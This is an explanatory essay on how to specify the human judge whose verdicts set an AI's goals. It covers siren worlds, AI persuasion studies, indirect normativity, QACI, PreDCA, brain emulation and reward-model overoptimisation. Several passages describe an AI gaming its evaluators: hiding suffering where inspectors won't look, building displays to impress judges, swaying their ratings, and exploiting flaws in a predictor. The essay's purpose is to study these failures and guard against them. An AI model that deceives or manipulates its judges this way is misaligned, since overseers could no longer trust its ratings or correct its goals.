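The judge who approved the hidden genocide happened to see pictures that didn't show it. An AI that searches for high ratings would make this much more likely. Stuart Armstrong illustrates the problem with an evil AI that is only allowed to design future worlds for people to inspect. If they approve a world, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI therefore designs a world that will pass every check the inspectors make, and puts as much suffering as it can into the parts they won't examine.

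Armstrong calls this a siren world. He imagines that his own siren world would seem confusing and slightly frightening at first, with a hint of something deeper. As he explored it, it would appear to confirm his half-formed ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, and he would find a satisfying answer to each doubt. The evil AI can make such a world because any set of checks people could carry out is far simpler than an entire future.

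Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the argument. The siren world is still one of the possible worlds, so a search through all of them for the most impressive can find it without ill will on anyone's part. Even if good worlds are far more common, since hiding suffering takes extra machinery, the search would also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, where everything serves to impress the inspector, whether or not anything terrible is going on. Suppose that one superintelligence looks after independently happy people and another controls lifelike puppets. If an inspector scores the two worlds, the second superintelligence can make its puppets do whatever earns the most points, while the happy people will be busy with their own lives.

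Armstrong's remedy is to search less thoroughly. An AI could pick at random among worlds that people consider good enough, or take the first such world it finds. In a reply to a commenter, he supposes that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or something like it. A random sample of 10^110 worlds would then contain about 10^10 acceptable ones and have roughly a one in 10^10 chance of containing a siren. An exhaustive search would certainly include the sirens. He also suggests searching only the futures that would follow from 25 real yes-or-no decisions. There are about 33 million of these, probably too few to include a marketing world, as long as no decision involves switching on an AI that is itself trying to impress the inspectors.

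Nobody knows the true proportions. The commenter objected that Armstrong had not shown that a narrower search would contain a better mix of worlds. Armstrong replied that the mix matters less than whether the sample contains an acceptable world and no siren. This is right for random samples, but a capable AI doesn't plan by drawing futures at random. Hibbard's acting agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, which is the kind of search that Armstrong warns against. The agent also builds the display that judges explore. Replacing "highest score" with "good enough" would mean missing some good outcomes, but that seems a reasonable trade-off when the judges can see only a small part of what they are rating.

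### How far can a conversation move an intact brain?

Armstrong's argument assumes that people are open to this kind of seduction. The best evidence so far on how easily AI moves people's opinions concerns ordinary political questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

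| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity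 for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

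If ratings of futures moved as much as these opinions did, one conversation with an AI could shift them by about 0.13 on Hibbard's scale from 0 to 1. That is far too small a shift to make the three patients in the earlier example prefer rewired brains (0.1) to a cure (0.8), but it is more than twice the gap between the ordinary cure and the cure that leaves them dependent on the AI. Judges' opinions might also shift more on strange futures than on familiar policies, because in the experiments the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue than among those who knew more (7.0 points versus 5.4).

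But most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. They also could not detect an effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a judge who knew that an AI wanted a high rating might be more guarded. The decay suggests letting judges wait before they give their rating, as a simple precaution. Waiting would not remove the influence of an AI that could talk to them again during that time.

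### Informing a judge changes the judge

In the experiments on policy, the AI was instructed to persuade by providing information, which an honest briefing also provides. A judge who knows nothing about a future can't rate it sensibly, but whoever informs her can influence her rating by choosing which facts to give, how many, and in what order, even if they are all true. Checking that the judge's brain was unaltered before the briefing is therefore not enough, because the briefing itself will change it slightly.

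In proposing coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that judges would change and tried to specify the right changes. An AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...". People would also have "grown up farther together", so their values would have developed in one another's company. Replacing people's actual judgements with the ones they would reach after such improvements is called idealisation. "Coherent" means that the AI should act where these improved wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The AI should also improve and interpret these wishes in the way people want. Yudkowsky meant this as the starting point for a process, not a rule to follow forever.

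Dearnaley doubts that anyone could predict very far ahead how people would grow up together. An AI would have to predict the development of a whole culture, in which small differences can grow into large ones, and which future discoveries by people and AIs would also affect. A simpler standard is what people would think of an outcome in hindsight, after trying it. This corrects for people wanting things that then disappoint them, but it gives the wrong answer about heroin, because trying heroin changes the person judging it. Dearnaley points out that the AI would need to know what people would think with all the benefits of hindsight but without the damage to their values. That requires deciding which changes count as damage, which the word "unaltered" was meant to settle.

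Even unlimited computing power might not produce a single answer. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that different ways of improving a person could lead to different values, and that it may be unclear which way has authority over her. One idealised self might be so enhanced that its wishes seem alien to her. She could call its insights wisdom or the result of having her mind hacked. Carlsmith thinks that at some point she has to decide what to value, because there may be no ideal self whose opinion settles it.

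Unaltered brains are hard to combine with idealised judgement, because a version of someone who had thought for a thousand years would differ from her far more than she would differ from herself on heroin. Defenders of idealised judgement can reply that reasons produced the change, so the brain counts as unaltered by the reasoning criterion. But a visitor to a siren world would also encounter reasons that all seemed good to him.

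### Judging a society of uploads

Suppose an AI asks people today to rate a future in which almost everybody has had their brain scanned and now lives as a computer program. The uploaded people live for centuries, make friends, write music, and report that they are happy. This future could be wonderful or dreadful, depending largely on whether the programs have experiences, because if they don't, humanity has died out and been replaced by programs that only behave like people.

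The display can't show whether the uploads are conscious, because they would look and talk the same either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge values the future with uploads at 0.9 if they are conscious and at 0 if they are not. She then rates it at 0.9 × p, where p is the probability she gives to their being conscious. She rates the alternative, a future of pleasant cities full of ordinary people, at 0.6.

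| Judge | p | Rating of the uploads | Future the AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, after a short look | 0.3 | 0.27 | Cities |
| Briefed by experts who disagree | 0.6 | 0.54 | Cities |
| Briefed by an AI that favours uploading | 0.75 | 0.68 | Uploads |
| Idealised, and convinced that uploads are conscious | 1.0 | 0.90 | Uploads |
| Idealised, and now caring only about living bodies | 1.0 | 0.00 | Cities |

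The raw judge is the most faithful sample of an unaltered brain, but her low rating comes mostly from ignorance. The experts double her rating without changing the outcome. The AI's briefing raises it by a further 0.135, which reverses the decision. A single conversation moved people's opinions on policy by about as much. Nobody could tell from her rating alone whether the AI had informed her or manipulated her.

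The two idealised judges agree about the facts but reach opposite decisions, because one of them has changed her view of what matters. The formula 0.9 × p therefore no longer describes her. If both began as the same woman and thought things through in different circumstances, the designers choose the future when they choose those circumstances.

In a case like this, it would help to ask judges separately how good this future would be if the uploads are conscious and how good it would be if they are not. The raw judge and both briefed judges would answer 0.9 and 0, since the briefings changed only what they believed. The AI would need their unaltered brains only for these two answers, and people could work out p separately, in public, with time to check one another's claims. A persuasive AI might still influence that debate, but its influence would be easier to spot there than in a single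 rating.

If the simulations are good enough, designers could also give copies of the same judge different briefings, and distrust any answer that depends on who briefed her or in what order. This would catch some manipulation, but not manipulation common to every briefing.

Splitting the question works only if "conscious" refers to something real. If an AI with a complete understanding of brains and computers found nothing that clearly matched the word, there would be no p to work out, and consciousness would pose the same problem as Wentworth's ghosts. The judges would then have to decide what they care about instead, and a brain that had never thought about the matter might have no answer.

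## Could an emulated or mathematically defined brain serve as the judge?

If the people who brief a judge can sway her, designers might want a judge whom nobody can reach. They could record a person in great detail before switching the AI on, and use the recording to specify whose judgement counts. Engineers might turn the recording into a whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to respond as that person's brain would. Or they might use the recording to define the brain mathematically, without building an emulation, and leave the AI to work out what that brain would conclude.

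An emulated brain would fail the requirement that judges be "non-digital", since an AI could edit it. A mathematical definition of a brain is harder to tamper with. If the AI's goal is whatever follows from certain numbers, overwriting the disk that stores them doesn't change what follows from them.

### A judge that nobody has to build

The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines indirect normativity as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The term is Nick Bostrom's, and coherent extrapolated volition is one version. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to write such a specification as mathematics. He didn't consider it an adequate solution, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if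 an AI pursued it without restrictions.

Suppose the designers choose a woman called Rosa. They first collect a large amount of data about her, such as brain scans and records of what she says and does. They then define her brain as the simplest system that would match the data, as *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, puts it. The usual way to make "simplest" exact is to consider every computer program that reproduces the data and give each one the weight

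2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight, so the shortest programs dominate.

The second step places the defined Rosa in an imaginary setting where she has enormous computing power and can make copies of herself to help her. She can think about what would be good for as long as she needs, perhaps for centuries. She then produces a utility function, and the AI's goal is to make the world score highly on it.

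Nobody could run this computation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post that criticises the proposal, compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody can count those primes, but *n* is still a definite number, and mathematicians can estimate it. A standard theorem implies that about one in 9 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime. The AI would likewise have to estimate Rosa's conclusions by reasoning about her. It might be nearly sure that she would reject a world of rewired brains, but have no idea what she would decide about virtual reality.

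An AI that knows it is uncertain has a reason to be careful. Suppose it thinks Rosa is equally likely to end up favouring cities or life in virtual reality, and it could learn more about which she would favour. The scores below are invented.

| What the AI does now | Score if she favours cities | Score if she favours virtual reality | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds cities everywhere | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
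| Moves everyone into virtual reality | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Keeps people safe and finds out more first | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Waiting is the best choice because the AI loses little by it and keeps both options open. But an AI that was confidently wrong about Rosa would not wait. Christiano later accepted the more basic worry that an AI might be capable enough to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition at all.

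Christiano has also considered having the judge score actions instead of worlds. In *Indirect decision theory*, he takes the value of a world to be how good one would judge it after idealised reflection, and asks whether an AI could apply the same test directly to its actions. He leaves open whether that would be a satisfactory substitute.

The AI can't flatter or drug the defined Rosa, but it might still influence her. With so much computing power, she could simulate the AI that is waiting for her answer. If her answer depends on how that AI would behave, it could gain by being the kind that leads her to choose an easy goal. Some early readers of the proposal considered this a strong objection to indirect normativity in general. One reply was that the process inside the definition should take no input from the AI and ignore it until those inside understand the danger. This safeguard depends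 on Rosa's caution, since nobody outside can enforce it.

### Finding the person in the world

Later designs differ mainly in how they identify the person and how much they leave for her to work out.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) identify Rosa by two computer files. On Monday, Rosa's computer generates a gigabyte of random data and stores it as a "question". By Tuesday she has saved another gigabyte as her "answer". The designers switch on the AI some time later. Its goal refers to what Rosa would have saved on Tuesday if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good utility function. If a day is too short, her answer can specify another interval whose question contains her notes, and so on.

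The mathematics has to locate these files in a description of the whole world. To do this, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a "carver" function, which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. Each split comes with a rule for finding the corresponding data in another world and a rule for replacing it with different data. Most of these rules produce garbage when applied to other worlds. The hope is that the rules that work will agree often enough to outweigh the ones that don't. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, give a full statement that they believe has most of the critical details.

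A gigabyte of random data makes a good label because it contains eight billion bits, so no other file will match it by chance. But someone might have backed up Rosa's disk, and the AI could later make more copies. The formula has to select the original over every copy, or "the answer" could mean a file that the AI wrote.

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, needs no label to identify the AI's user. It uses a formal theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which defines what it means for a given program to be running somewhere in the universe, and it counts a person as such a program. The AI looks for its precursors, which are programs that could have prevented it from existing by behaving differently. It then classifies the precursors to find its user, works out what the user wants, and helps.

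To work out what a user wants, Kosoy measures how well her behaviour serves a possible goal U. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. If Rosa follows the policy π, her behaviour gets the score

g(π | U) = −log₂ (chance that a random policy does at least as well by U)

and the AI favours goals for which g is large compared with the number of bits needed to describe U. Suppose only one random policy in 2^40 would get Rosa a cup of tea as reliably as her own does, and it takes 25 bits to describe wanting tea. That goal comes out 15 bits ahead. The goal of making exactly the movements she made fits her perfectly, but describing it takes about as many bits as it explains, so it gains nothing. (These numbers are invented.) A rock does not do well on any simple goal, so the method rightly finds nothing that a rock wants.

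Many people could have prevented any particular AI from being built, including the programmers' parents and whoever delivered the chips, so PreDCA depends heavily on its classification step. Kosoy wants a kind of handshake between the AI and the user to help pick out the right program. Leake designed QACI partly because it is hard to predict whether this kind of mathematics would capture the right part of the user's mind. But QACI requires Rosa to answer a question that may be too hard for her, while PreDCA only requires observing her normal behavior.

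June Ku's MetaEthical.AI relies mainly on a theory of minds. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. A program then finds the decision algorithm each brain carries out and derives the values that person would have if fully rational by their own standards. It expresses those values in terms of the events in the world that the person's concepts refer to. The designers supply the brains, so the AI doesn't choose whose values count.

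| Design | How it identifies the person | Judging time | Why the AI can't substitute someone easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's definition | Simplest match to recorded data | When designers record the data, followed by imaginary deliberation | The data are part of the goal |
| QACI | Two files and the interval between them | An interval before the AI exists | The files predate the AI |
| PreDCA | Programs that could have prevented the AI | The user's past | The AI can't change who its precursors were |
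| MetaEthical.AI | Brains in a model that designers supply | The moment the model describes | The list of brains is an input |

All four designs put the judge in the past or in a fixed description, so the AI has no reason to alter anyone to change the verdict. But it could still gain from making people docile, as with Hibbard's fixed judging time.

Christiano's design and MetaEthical.AI differ on who should do the philosophy. *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a post written in response to Christiano, argues that he formalised how to hand the problem safely to simulated people but left open how they would solve it. The post favours using neuroscience to find the human decision procedure, idealising that procedure by its own criteria, and giving the result to an AI. Ku's design is close to this. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* preferred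 Christiano's because it assumes less about what morality is. The commenter also doubted that people's basic norms determine their moral views, since those views may depend heavily on which status games people are playing.

If the commenter is right, a program that idealises each brain by its own standards might give no definite answer, or might extend the standards of whatever group the person was trying to impress at the time. It also has the problem of the woman brought up to obey her husband, whose higher-order wish is to be more obedient. But Christiano's Rosa would also bring her upbringing into the imaginary room, so leaving the philosophy to her makes these difficulties harder to see without removing them.

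### What else could match the data?

A definition can pick out the wrong thing even if the data are accurate. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) describes how this might happen when designers define a person by the shortest program that fits the data.

The shortest program might describe the universe. A model of Rosa's brain has to specify an enormous number of connections. If the universe is deterministic and has simple laws and a simple beginning, a program could instead contain those laws and an address that says where to find the data. An address can be very short. About 300 bits are enough to single out any cubic millimetre in the observable universe. Such a program would reproduce every recording of Rosa exactly, but it contains no separate Rosa whom anyone could put in an imaginary room. (If physics is irreducibly random, the program also needs to specify how the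 random events turned out, which could make it far longer.)

The second hazard is a simulator. One of the short programs may describe a world where intelligent beings have vast resources, know that somebody is using definitions of this kind, and want to control the answer. They could reproduce all the data about Rosa, then switch to answers of their own choosing once the definition requires a utility function. This could happen even if such a world sounds far-fetched, because the programs only need to be short and fit the data, not describe anything real.

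One objection is that minds are fragile, so any small error in a model would ruin it. Christiano replies that fragility helps, because a slightly wrong model of a person soon makes predictions that observation can rule out. This seems right for ordinary errors. If designers hold back half of Rosa's recordings, a broken model will fail to predict them. But a simulator would pass this test, since it has no reason to depart from Rosa's real behaviour until the answer matters. More data would not help either, unless it made the honest model shorter relative to the simulator.

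Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, doesn't need the extra rules that the usual approach adds to a description of the world to specify where the observer is. Those rules make false descriptions relatively attractive, so without them a hypothesis about simulators no longer has an overwhelming advantage. Kosoy would also add a filter that makes the AI disbelieve any hypothesis with a powerful or unhumanlike creator. Nobody has shown that this is enough, and the filter could misfire, for instance by counting a large AI company as a powerful creator.

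The definition could also pick out the wrong person simply because it has too little data. If the recording consists of a few hours of conversation, many different people would fit it, and the definition would return a weighted mixture of them. Almost any of them would be an adequate judge of whether to choose a cure or a lobotomy. The mixture would matter on harder questions, because it would include people who agree with Rosa only about the things she happened to mention.

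### A thousand years in a room

Even if the definition finds Rosa, the person who delivers the verdict will have lived for centuries under conditions that no human has experienced. Suppose she has a one in a thousand chance each year of becoming permanently obsessed or deranged. Her chance of still being sound would be about 90 per cent after a hundred years and 37 per cent after a thousand. Nobody knows the real rate, but even a low one matters over such a long time.

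Rosa's copies could check one another, and she could restart any that seemed to have drifted. But they share her blind spots, and a judge who has drifted slowly may not notice. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether Rosa's opinions in year 900 reflected wisdom or damage, for the same reasons that idealised judgement is hard to evaluate in general.

*Implementing our considered judgment* avoids the need for long lives. It defines Rosa's considered judgement about a question as the answer she would reach after a few days with the usual tools and an oracle. She can ask the oracle any other question, and it immediately replies with her considered judgement about that question, defined in the same way. If she wanted to know how long a flight would take, she could ask about the weather and the competence of the crew, and the version of her who considered the crew could ask about each crew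 member.

If every question led to ten more, down to six levels below the first, the answer would draw on 1,111,111 separate deliberations. At three days each, that is about 9,100 years of thought, though no version of Rosa would age more than three days after the recording. The chained intervals in QACI work in much the same way.

This limits the drift of any one mind, but errors can still spread through the answers. A mistake that Rosa reliably makes on a Wednesday appears in every branch, and a seductive argument can pass from one version to the next in a short note. The definition can also be circular. If she settles question A by asking about B, and settles B by asking about A, several pairs of answers may be consistent, and the definition doesn't determine which pair is correct. Designers could fix this by limiting the number of levels, but the verdict would then be less informed.

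### Is a copy without a body unaltered?

By the date criterion, the recording is unaltered, but the Rosa who has thought for a week is altered. By the intervention criterion, the copy would awkwardly count as altered even if her opinions stayed the same, because moving a mind into a computer is about as drastic a physical change as one could make. Under the endorsement criterion, Rosa could at least agree beforehand. The reasoning criterion is the most useful here because the answer depends on how the copy lives.

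Long isolation often makes prisoners anxious and confused, and there is little reason to expect a faithful copy of a person to cope better. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises the same difficulty about the body. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which suggests leaving hunger out of the model. But being able to feel hunger may be part of why people care about others who are hungry. The model might therefore include hunger but have the copy make no decisions until it has eaten. The author also thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so the model may also need to include a body that can walk and a couch to lie on.

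*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* concludes that each of these choices is a hidden ethical decision, and that the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong with "how long do we run the simulation?". The objection has some merit, but it would be less worrying if most reasonable settings led to similar verdicts, which the post accepts might happen. Designers can't check this by running the copy, because nobody can run it for long enough. They would have to ask the AI to estimate whether changing a setting, such as the couch, changes the result.

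The designers would find it harder to give Rosa company than furniture. Friends often notice that someone is becoming strange before she notices it herself. Copies of Rosa could talk to one another, but they would have few of the disagreements that she would have with other people. The designers could instead define fifty different people and let them live together, but they would have to choose the fifty, and the loudest might dominate the others for centuries.

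QACI avoids much of this because Rosa's interval takes place in the ordinary world, where she can have lunch and ring her sister. But on the real Monday the file contained noise, so if Rosa opens it and finds a readable question, she can infer that she is in one of the hypothetical cases and that a powerful AI may act on her answer. Knowing this might make her reason less like herself.

Christiano later moved towards judges who, ideally, couldn't tell that they were part of a procedure for choosing an AI's goals. The AI predicts what real people would say about their own near future while it protects them, and they can pass the decision on to slightly later versions of themselves. He pointed out that people in a possible future who learn that something in their past went badly may still keep quiet about it, because saying so could lead the AI to choose a future in which they don't exist.

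### May anyone run a copy that can suffer?

The definition does not require anyone to simulate Rosa. An AI could estimate her conclusions from general knowledge without creating anything that has feelings, as a novelist can work out what a character would say. But the most accurate estimate might come from simulating her in detail, and an AI that cares only about accuracy would then have a reason to do so. A thousand copies run for 500 years each would live through half a million years in total, perhaps more miserably than the designers intended.

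Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that acceptable AI development should avoid both creating unaligned AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration. These aims conflict when the judge is an emulation. The more closely the copy reproduces Rosa's reactions, the more trustworthy its verdict and the stronger the case that it can suffer.

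The conflict might be less severe than it looks. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. A judge only needs to give the right answers, so a simulation would be enough. The simulation could report Rosa's grief without feeling any if experience depends on the physical processes themselves, but it would feel the grief if experience depends only on the structure. Philosophers have not settled which is true, and designers would need to know before they could be confident that running a thousand copies is ethical.

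If they put the chance that the copies have experiences at one in ten, they would still be creating 50,000 years of experience in expectation. The real Rosa could consent to the recording, but the copies would inherit her consent along with her memories, and some of them might come to regret it. A minimal safeguard would let any copy end its session and count this as a refusal to answer. That would bias the sample towards copies who found the work bearable, but this seems acceptable.

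The problem also applies to Hibbard's simulated judges. To learn that a future is horrible, the AI may have to show it to a great many judges and horrify them.

An emulation is an especially odd judge of the society of uploads, because the answer depended on whether scanned people are conscious, and the emulation is itself a scanned person. If nobody tells it that it is a copy, it will answer as Rosa would, without knowing the most relevant fact. If somebody does tell it, it will probably insist that it is conscious, but an unconscious copy would insist on that too.

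### How far along is brain emulation?

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. They have completed this process only for small brains and small pieces of larger ones.

| Tissue | Published | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | About 7,000 |
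| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | 3,016 neurons | About 548,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | About 50 million |
| Human cortex, about one cubic millimetre | 2024 | About 57,000 cells | About 150 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, about one cubic millimetre | 2025 | About 200,000 cells | About 523 million |

In 2025 researchers also released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many as the adult fly brain in the table. The images of the human fragment took up 1.4 petabytes. At the same rate, the images alone for a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up about 1.7 million petabytes.

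An emulation also needs more than a wiring map. The group that mapped the mouse tissue first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the animal watched videos, because structure alone does not show what the cells do. Another team simulated the whole fly brain from its wiring and the likely chemical type of each neuron. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on living flies supported many of the model's predictions.

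That is impressive for a model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. But the model left out direct electrical connections between cells and the slower chemical signals that alter mood and arousal, and its connections did not change with experience. A judge without these features could not remember the start of a briefing by its end. The rest may not follow quickly. The roundworm's wiring has been public for four decades, and researchers still lack a model that reproduces everything the animal does.

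*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) proposes training a model on recordings instead of starting with the brain's wiring. The simplest model would predict an animal's next behaviour and brain activity from its previous behaviour and activity. The most complete would capture nearly all the causal structure connecting brain activity and behaviour, and its output would be indistinguishable from the real animal's. Present instruments are far from being able to record every neuron in a living human brain.

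Another drawback of slicing is that it requires a dead brain. Unless a healthy volunteer agreed to die for the project, the first human judge would probably be someone old or ill, whose brain had changed in the last months of life. The designers would then have to decide, without being able to consult the patient, whether to repair the emulation before asking it anything, which raises the question of treatment and restoration again.

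If a capable AI arrives before human emulation does, designers who want an emulated judge will have to ask an AI to build it, and that AI will be able to influence the judge. A mathematical definition avoids this problem because its recordings can come from people alive now. Rosa could save her two files on an ordinary laptop. However, nobody yet knows how to build an AI that would reliably adopt either definition as its goal.

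## Could the judgements be predicted from ratings, records or brain recordings?

Designers who can't copy a person's brain or define it mathematically can still try to predict what the person would say. Hibbard's learned model of society would do this for everybody at once, but it is far beyond present technology. Engineers already build cruder predictors from human ratings, interviews, experiments, old books and electrical recordings of the brain. They can then stop updating a predictor and let an AI score outcomes with it. If the AI later changes what people think, their new opinions won't affect the scores.

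### Reward models

Chatbot developers already use predictors of this kind, called reward models. The data are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and a standard formula turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The trained model can then score any new answer, including one that nobody has read.

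Designers could apply this method to the proposal by asking people to compare descriptions of futures before the AI starts acting, and then freezing the reward model. The judging time is then the date they collect the ratings. This is the easiest way to get an unaltered judge, and it might work well for modest purposes. But the AI then has to score well with a program that imitates people imperfectly, and it can do that without satisfying any people.

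### Why the highest score disappoints

An AI that picks the option with the highest predicted score also tends to pick one that the predictor overrates. Suppose it compares ten equally good options, and the predictor's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The option with the highest error then gets the highest score. On average, that error is about 1.5 standard deviations above zero (the standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors). With 1,000 options, it is about 3.2.

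| Options compared | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations | The same on a scale from 0 to 1, if the standard deviation is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.24 |

The predictor in this example is right on average about every option, so the overrating comes entirely from picking the top score. In the earlier example of the three patients, the cure and the cure that left them dependent on the AI differed by only 0.05, which an overrating of 0.16 could easily hide.

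Here the AI loses nothing, because every option is as good as the others. When options do differ, part of a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true quality and error are both normal and independent. For errors that average zero, it is

expected true score = average + (predicted score − average) × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

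where V_true is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the true scores and V_error that of the errors. If the two are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The outcome will be worse than the AI predicted, but a more thorough search still leads to a better choice on average.

This reassuring result depends on the errors being equally large for every kind of option. A predictor that has learned from familiar cases will probably make larger errors about strange ones. Suppose ordinary futures are really worth 0.6 and strange futures are really worth 0.1, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for ordinary futures and 0.25 for strange ones. If the AI looks at ten of each, the best ordinary future scores about 0.68 on average and the best strange one about 0.48, so the AI usually picks an ordinary future. If it looks at 1,000 of each, the best ordinary future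 scores about 0.76 on average and the best strange one about 0.91, so it usually picks a strange future. The predictor and the people it imitates are the same in both cases, so the result is much worse only because the AI looked at more options.

### What happens in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured this decline in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then either picked whichever of *n* answers a small model scored highest, or trained a language model to write answers that the small model scored highly. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

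For picking the best of *n*, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

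Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in these methods too, using another language model's verdicts as the gold standard.

More ratings help, but by less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also analysed a simple mathematical model, in which the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

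√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the system may move from its usual behaviour. If K isn't the limiting factor, doubling the improvement means raising M to the fourth power, which would turn 1,000 comparisons into a trillion. The formula fitted the experiments closely. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain log M fitted almost equally well, and under that rule doubling would take only a million. Either way, designers can't count on buying enough human ratings to make an unlimited search safe.

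All these experiments used a program in place of the human judges, so they show how one program fails to imitate another. Real people are less consistent than the gold models, which should make them harder to imitate. Aouad and colleagues partly tested this by adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and the general pattern remained.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and argue that a fixed score for outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe if the AI pursuing it is capable enough. Their main theorem concerns how much information about people's real preferences the score must contain to be safe:

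information needed ≥ D / p

Here D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome (strictly, the most attainable one). The formula divides by p because people don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If they describe only one good future, the AI may find that it can't bring it about, so the score has to cover a great many alternatives. In the example of an AI that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the score might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

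The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the problem remains. People's values seem to generalise better than that, since someone who objects to one massacre will object to nearly all of them. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a frozen score can fail catastrophically more strongly than it supports any estimate of how many ratings would prevent such a failure.

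### Searching less, or checking the winner

Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to limit how hard the AI optimises. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the right limit can give better results than acting without any information. Armstrong gave similar advice about siren worlds. However, the right limit is hard to find because the predicted score keeps rising after the true score has started to fall.

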